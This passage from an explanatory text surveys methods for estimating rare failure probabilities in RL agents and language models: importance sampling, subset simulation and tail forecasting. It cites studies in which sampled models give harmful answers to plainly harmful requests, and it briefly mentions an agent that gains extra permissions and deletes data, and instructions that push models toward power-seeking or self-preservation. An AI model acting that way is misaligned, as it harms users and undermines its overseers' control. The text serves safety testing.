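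Stating the assumptions is more useful if the developer also reports how much p changes when they are slightly wrong. For the drifting aircraft, the simulations give p as 9.85 × 10⁻¹², give or take 10%, but changing the gust size by 10% in either direction, or adding a correlation of 0.1, gives values from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁹. That range leaves out the one-in-a-million storm, which only weather records or knowledge of the atmosphere could rule out.

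## Rare failures in learned agents and language models

A reinforcement learning agent fails often early in training and rarely by the end. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) used the early failures to guide tests of the finished agent, which failed too rarely to provide enough examples of its own.

### Learning from an agent's earlier failures

Researchers tested two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a car around a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body and had to keep it upright from a random standing pose. The trained humanoid agent typically fell once in about 110,000 runs. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent needed for training.

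In this method, the tester chooses only how a run starts and leaves the rest to chance:

1. During training, record each starting condition, whether the agent failed, and how far its training had progressed.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the chance of failure from a given starting condition.
3. Draw a batch of random starting conditions and run the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted chance.
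4. Repeat step 3 with new batches until the agent fails.

| | Car, random runs | Car, guided runs | Humanoid, random runs | Humanoid, guided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes | 77 hours | 6 minutes |
| Runs to estimate p to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The guided search needed 198 times fewer runs for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for the car and 70 for the humanoid, which reduces the time saving to factors of 27 and 61. The saving was smaller for estimating the failure probability p, at factors of 14 and 34, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one.

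To estimate p, they used importance sampling over the starting conditions. The best proposal multiplies the ordinary probability of each start by the square root of the agent's chance of failing from it. Suppose the agent always falls from one pose and falls one time in 100 from another. The proposal then boosts the first pose ten times as much as the second, not 100 times as much, because the uncertain outcomes from the second pose take more runs to measure. If the start determined the outcome, every chance would be 0 or 1, so the square root would change nothing and the proposal would be the failure distribution.

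The method assumes that the finished agent fails from the same kinds of starts as its predecessors. The predictor doesn't have to match the finished agent's failure rate. If further training made falls ten times rarer from every pose, the ranking of the poses and the proposal would stay the same. But training might eliminate falls from leaning poses and leave only falls from twisted ones, which had caused few of the early failures. The search would then concentrate on the wrong poses, and the estimate of p would usually be too low.

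Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They suggest running ordinary Monte Carlo simulation alongside the guided estimate, which at most doubles the computation, and using the Monte Carlo result if it includes several failures. In their tests, they could check the estimates against millions of ordinary runs. An estimate that missed a failure mode accounting for half of p would still fall within a tolerance of a factor of three, although they report that other tolerances changed the results little.

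The researchers also tried replaying the starts that had caused failures during training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, and for one agent it found none. That agent had learned to cope with those poses but still fell from others.

### What is random in a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software either draws one at random according to these probabilities or always takes the most probable. With random draws, a test run has two sources of chance, the user's prompt and the draw of the tokens.

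The disturbance model is exact for the sampled tokens, because the language model calculates their probabilities, but the tester has to assume a distribution for the prompts, just as for the behavior of pilots or other drivers.

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This is a true probability, unlike the density of a sequence of gusts, so it doesn't depend on units and the tester can compare answers of different lengths. Since the model gives only one answer per run, the failure probability for a prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all its failing answers. The probability of the most likely failing answer is therefore a lower bound on that sum, and adding the probability of each further failing answer raises the bound.

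The bound can be far below the true probability. Suppose the most likely wording of an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5. That wording has a probability of 0.5²⁰, or about 10⁻⁶. If each token also has one synonym with a probability of 0.25, and using it doesn't affect the other tokens' probabilities, there are about a million ways to word the answer, with a total probability of 0.75²⁰, or about 0.003. The model then gives the answer about once in 315 runs, which is about 3,300 times as often as it produces the most likely wording. With 40 tokens, the factor would be about 11 million.

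A search in the style of AST would look for a prompt and a failing answer that together maximize

ln P(prompt) + ln P(answer given the prompt)

Without the first term, an optimizer can find failures that are too rare to come up in practice, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. But any exact prompt is improbable too, so one prompt and one answer are weak evidence of how often a model fails across all its users. Estimating that rate requires summing over many prompts, many answers, or both.

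### Rare outputs from random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the case in which only the prompt is random. Their models had one, two or four layers and always output the most probable next token. The prompts were strings of tokens drawn independently, for example from Python code or English text. The task was to estimate how often a model would output a given token, for tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

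Each method could run the model 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times, too few for random sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The reference values came from 2³² runs, or about 4.3 billion. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in that many runs, so the rarest reference values have a relative error of nearly 50%.

They compared two approaches. The first was importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution that favors those likely to produce the target token. One version adjusts the probabilities at each position in the prompt separately. The other uses a Markov chain that changes one token at a time and visits prompts in proportion to P(prompt) × exp(score/T), where the score measures how strongly the model favors the target token and T is a constant. The logarithm of this expression is log P(prompt) + score/T, which trades off likelihood against closeness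 to failure, much like the reward in AST.

The second approach doesn't need to find a prompt that produces the token. Its best version has four steps:

1. Run the model on random prompts and record its internal activations just before it chooses a token.
2. Split each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, one of which lies in a direction that favors the target token.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which turns n real runs into n² artificial ones.
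4. Count how often the target token wins among the artificial runs.

Importance sampling did better in these experiments. Wu and Hilton still see a reason to develop the second approach, because the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when searching for an input that produces it is hopeless. If a model's output were a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but one could estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random.

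Their comparison depended on how they scored errors. With p for the true probability and q for the estimate, the penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Several methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester who needs an estimate doesn't have.

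Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and needs no such adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no suitable prompt and returned zero. The method that recombines activations never returned zero, but it overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. It treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

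Parulekar and Liu also added a new method, which works like subset simulation but alters the activations instead of the prompt. Its miss distance is the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method was the most accurate on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombining method did better because it mostly overestimated. The new method draws activations from a fitted distribution, and Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to tails that didn't match the real ones, the same difficulty that a tester has with rare gusts.

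### Rare answers to a single prompt

A model that draws its tokens at random may answer a prompt safely once and fail on the same prompt later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random draws, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

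They measure such probabilities with fewer answers by importance sampling from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Both models give the exact probability of any answer, so the importance weights are easy to calculate. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the estimates matched those from 10,000 answers by the unmodified model, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. But at that level, 10,000 answers from the unmodified model contain only about one failure, so the reference values are rough.

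A second language model decided which answers were harmful. If such a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a model that never fails will appear to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. More sampling, with or without importance weights, makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the judge's error.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, aimed at much rarer failures, for which a tester may have no examples to build a proposal from. Their method also uses a modified copy of the model, but it trains the copy's weights step by step:

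1. Start with an exact copy of the model and draw a batch of answers from it.
2. Score the answers with a *surrogate*, a smooth measure that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely.
3. Change the copy's weights to raise the surrogate, with a penalty for moving its token probabilities away from the original's.
4. Strengthen the penalty if the importance weights have become too uneven, and relax it if they are more even than necessary.
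5. Repeat with new batches, then draw a final set of answers and estimate p from their weights.

The surrogate is separate from the definition of failure, so it can be broader than that definition. Suppose an AI agent fails if it obtains extra permissions and then deletes important data. A surrogate could reward the delete command, because the failure requires it. Some of the resulting runs would be harmless, and these count as zero in the estimate. A surrogate that is too narrow is more dangerous, because the copy may never learn some of the ways to fail.

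To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues used events unrelated to safety, such as the appearance of a chosen token in the model's answer. The probability of such an event can be measured precisely even if the token never appears. At each step of an ordinary run, the model calculates the probability that the token comes next. These probabilities are added until the token appears or the answer ends, and averaging the sums over many runs gives an unbiased estimate of p. For the rarest events tested on the two models, these reference values had relative errors of only about 1%.

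The table shows how many answers each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The first three rows are averages over ten events, each with a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.

| Event | Model | Length of answer (tokens) | Answers, modified copy | Answers, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | GPT-2 Small | 10 | 349 | 87 million |
| One token | GPT-2 Small | 50 | 1,103 | 92 million |
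| One token | Gemma-2 | 10 | 1,445 | 135 million |
| Three tokens in a set order (p = 1.25 × 10⁻⁶) | GPT-2 Small | 10 | 1,152 | 2.4 million |
| Three tokens in any order (p = 3.7 × 10⁻⁶) | GPT-2 Small | 10 | 4,096 | 0.8 million |

Training each copy for a single-token event takes another 38,400 answers. Even with training included, the method needed about 950 times less computing than Monte Carlo simulation in the second row, 35 times less in the fourth and 11 times less in the last. Monte Carlo needed less computing for the three-token events with probabilities above 10⁻⁴. The last event is harder than the one before it because three tokens can appear in six orders, and the copy has to cover them all.

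### Under-coverage

Yang and colleagues use *under-coverage* for a proposal that gives some failing answers too little probability compared with the original model. If the proposal gives each token of a 20-token failing answer half its original probability, the answer appears 2²⁰, or about a million, times less often, and has a weight of about a million when it does appear. The proposal may still fail in most runs, but always in other ways.

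They split the relative variance per run into two parts:

(1 − r)/r + χ²/r

Here r is the share of the proposal's runs that fail, and χ² measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of the different failures. If it raises them all by the same factor, χ² is zero. For the drifting aircraft with a mean drop of 3 m, r is one-half and χ² is about 3.4, which gives the relative variance of 7.7. With a mean drop of 5 m, the first part vanishes because nearly every run fails, so the variance of 140,000 comes entirely from χ².

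Training tends to make under-coverage worse. Each update uses the current copy's answers, so it favors failures the copy has already found and makes the others even harder to find. The penalty in step 3, a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copy and the original, counteracts this. It is averaged over the copy's answers, so an ordinary batch is enough to measure it. A penalty on χ² would match the goal more directly, but χ² depends mostly on answers the copy almost never gives.

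If the copy never produces a certain kind of failure, neither the penalty nor the observed weights can reveal it, as with the aircraft that can also fail by rising. The reference values in these experiments would have exposed such an omission, but a real safety failure with a probability of 10⁻⁹ usually has no reference value.

Small errors also compound over a long answer, as they do over a long sequence of gusts. If the ratio between the original's and the copy's probabilities for each token has a random error of about 10%, the weight is typically off by a factor of two after 50 tokens and by a factor of about 22,000 after 10,000 tokens, which an agent might write during a long task. Yang and colleagues tested answers of at most 50 tokens, so their results don't show that the method works for long agent runs.

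### From a small test to a large deployment

Jones and colleagues let both the prompt and the answer vary. A developer might test a thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive millions, and the worst of those millions will probably be worse than any in the test. Their method forecasts how much worse:

1. Draw test prompts from the same source as the future ones.
2. For each prompt, estimate the probability P that the model's answer shows the unwanted behavior.
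3. Take the ten prompts with the highest P and convert each P to −ln(−ln P).
4. Plot these values against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to one prompt in n, where n is the number of prompts in the deployment.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent of P by the same factor. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a P of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a P of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.002, for one prompt in 10,000 and about 0.017 for one in 100,000. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not for all.

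In tests of requests for dangerous information, forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, the share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted one curve to all the prompts.

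Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful answer, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings of that answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also tried the method on ordinary instructions, such as telling a model to act as a sales or medical assistant. They forecast how strongly the worst of these instructions would push the model toward power-seeking or self-preserving choices. The average error in the probability was 0.05, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a model may behave differently when it acts freely.

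The total risk depends on every prompt, not only the worst one. If 100,000 prompts each have a P of 10⁻⁵, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even though no single prompt looks alarming. The method can also forecast this chance by drawing some values of P from the test and others from the extended line.

The forecast assumes that the tail of the distribution keeps the same shape beyond the recorded data. If one user in a million writes a kind of prompt that is absent from the test, the ten highest values do not reflect it. Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts for deployments with a different mix of prompts, and their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests.

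### Learning the stages for subset simulation

Subset simulation requires a miss distance, but there is no obvious way to measure how close a conversation came to a safety violation. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn such a measure from labeled examples. They use a neural network to convert each example into a list of numbers, then choose a score that is higher for failures than for safe examples. Subset simulation uses this score to set its thresholds.

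The first test of the method used a classifier of handwritten digits that made errors on about 0.4% of slightly altered images. The method's estimates were within about 0.3% of the true average, while a standard version of subset simulation gave more than twice the true value.

For language models, they use the internal activations of a model that judges whether answers are safe. The score doesn't separate the two groups perfectly, so the method estimates the probability of a high score and then corrects it:

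P(violation) = P(high score) × precision / recall

Precision is the share of high-scoring answers that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that score high. If 2 in 10,000 answers score high, precision is 0.6, and recall is 0.8, the estimated violation rate is 1.5 in 10,000.

Wang and colleagues report an average error of 2.6%, but the reference values were uncertain by 27.9%, so the result doesn't establish that the true error is that small. The formula follows from the definitions of precision and recall, so if the tester measures everything on the same records, the formula returns the observed violation rate whatever the quality of the score. The correction is also specific to one kind of adversarial user. When Wang and colleagues applied it to another kind without refitting it, the error rose to about 42%.

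With 95% confidence, the method's estimate is at most 20 times the true violation probability, even if the tester stops at an early stage. This assumes that the Markov chains don't overestimate the pass rate of each stage on average. The result is a lower bound on the violation probability, but a safety case would need an upper bound.

### The mix of users

Wang and colleagues assume that a fraction η of users are adversarial and that the others never cause a violation. The overall probability of a violation is then η times the probability for an adversarial user, which was between 5% and 25% in their data. With η = 0.001, the overall probability is between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. If η could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.01, the result varies by a factor of 100, so an error of a few percent in the estimator is negligible by comparison.

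Under these assumptions, the tester doesn't need a rare-event method. Violations are rare only because adversarial users are rare, and the tester can simulate those users directly. Between 300 and 1,900 ordinary runs would measure the violation rate among them to within 10%, and multiplying that rate by η gives the overall violation rate. Rare-event methods are necessary when failures are rare within every group, or when nobody knows which prompts belong to the dangerous group.

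In general, the failure probability is an average over all kinds of prompts, weighted by how often each occurs. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Failure probability | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.99% | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Unusual but innocent | 1% | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
| Adversarial | 0.01% | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |

Adversarial prompts make up only one in 10,000 prompts but account for 98% of the total risk. If their share were ten times smaller, the total risk would fall from 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ without any change in the model. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about one adversarial prompt, so the tester would have almost no data on them.

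Sorting prompts into a few kinds may also be too coarse. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to get around the model's safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the others. They had more success combining estimates for many prompts and using extreme value theory to predict the average and worst harm on new ones.

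The mix of prompts also changes after release, because users who get a refusal can rephrase their request or try again. If the tester reports a separate failure probability for each kind of prompt, others can recalculate the overall probability when the mix changes, though new kinds of prompts require new tests.
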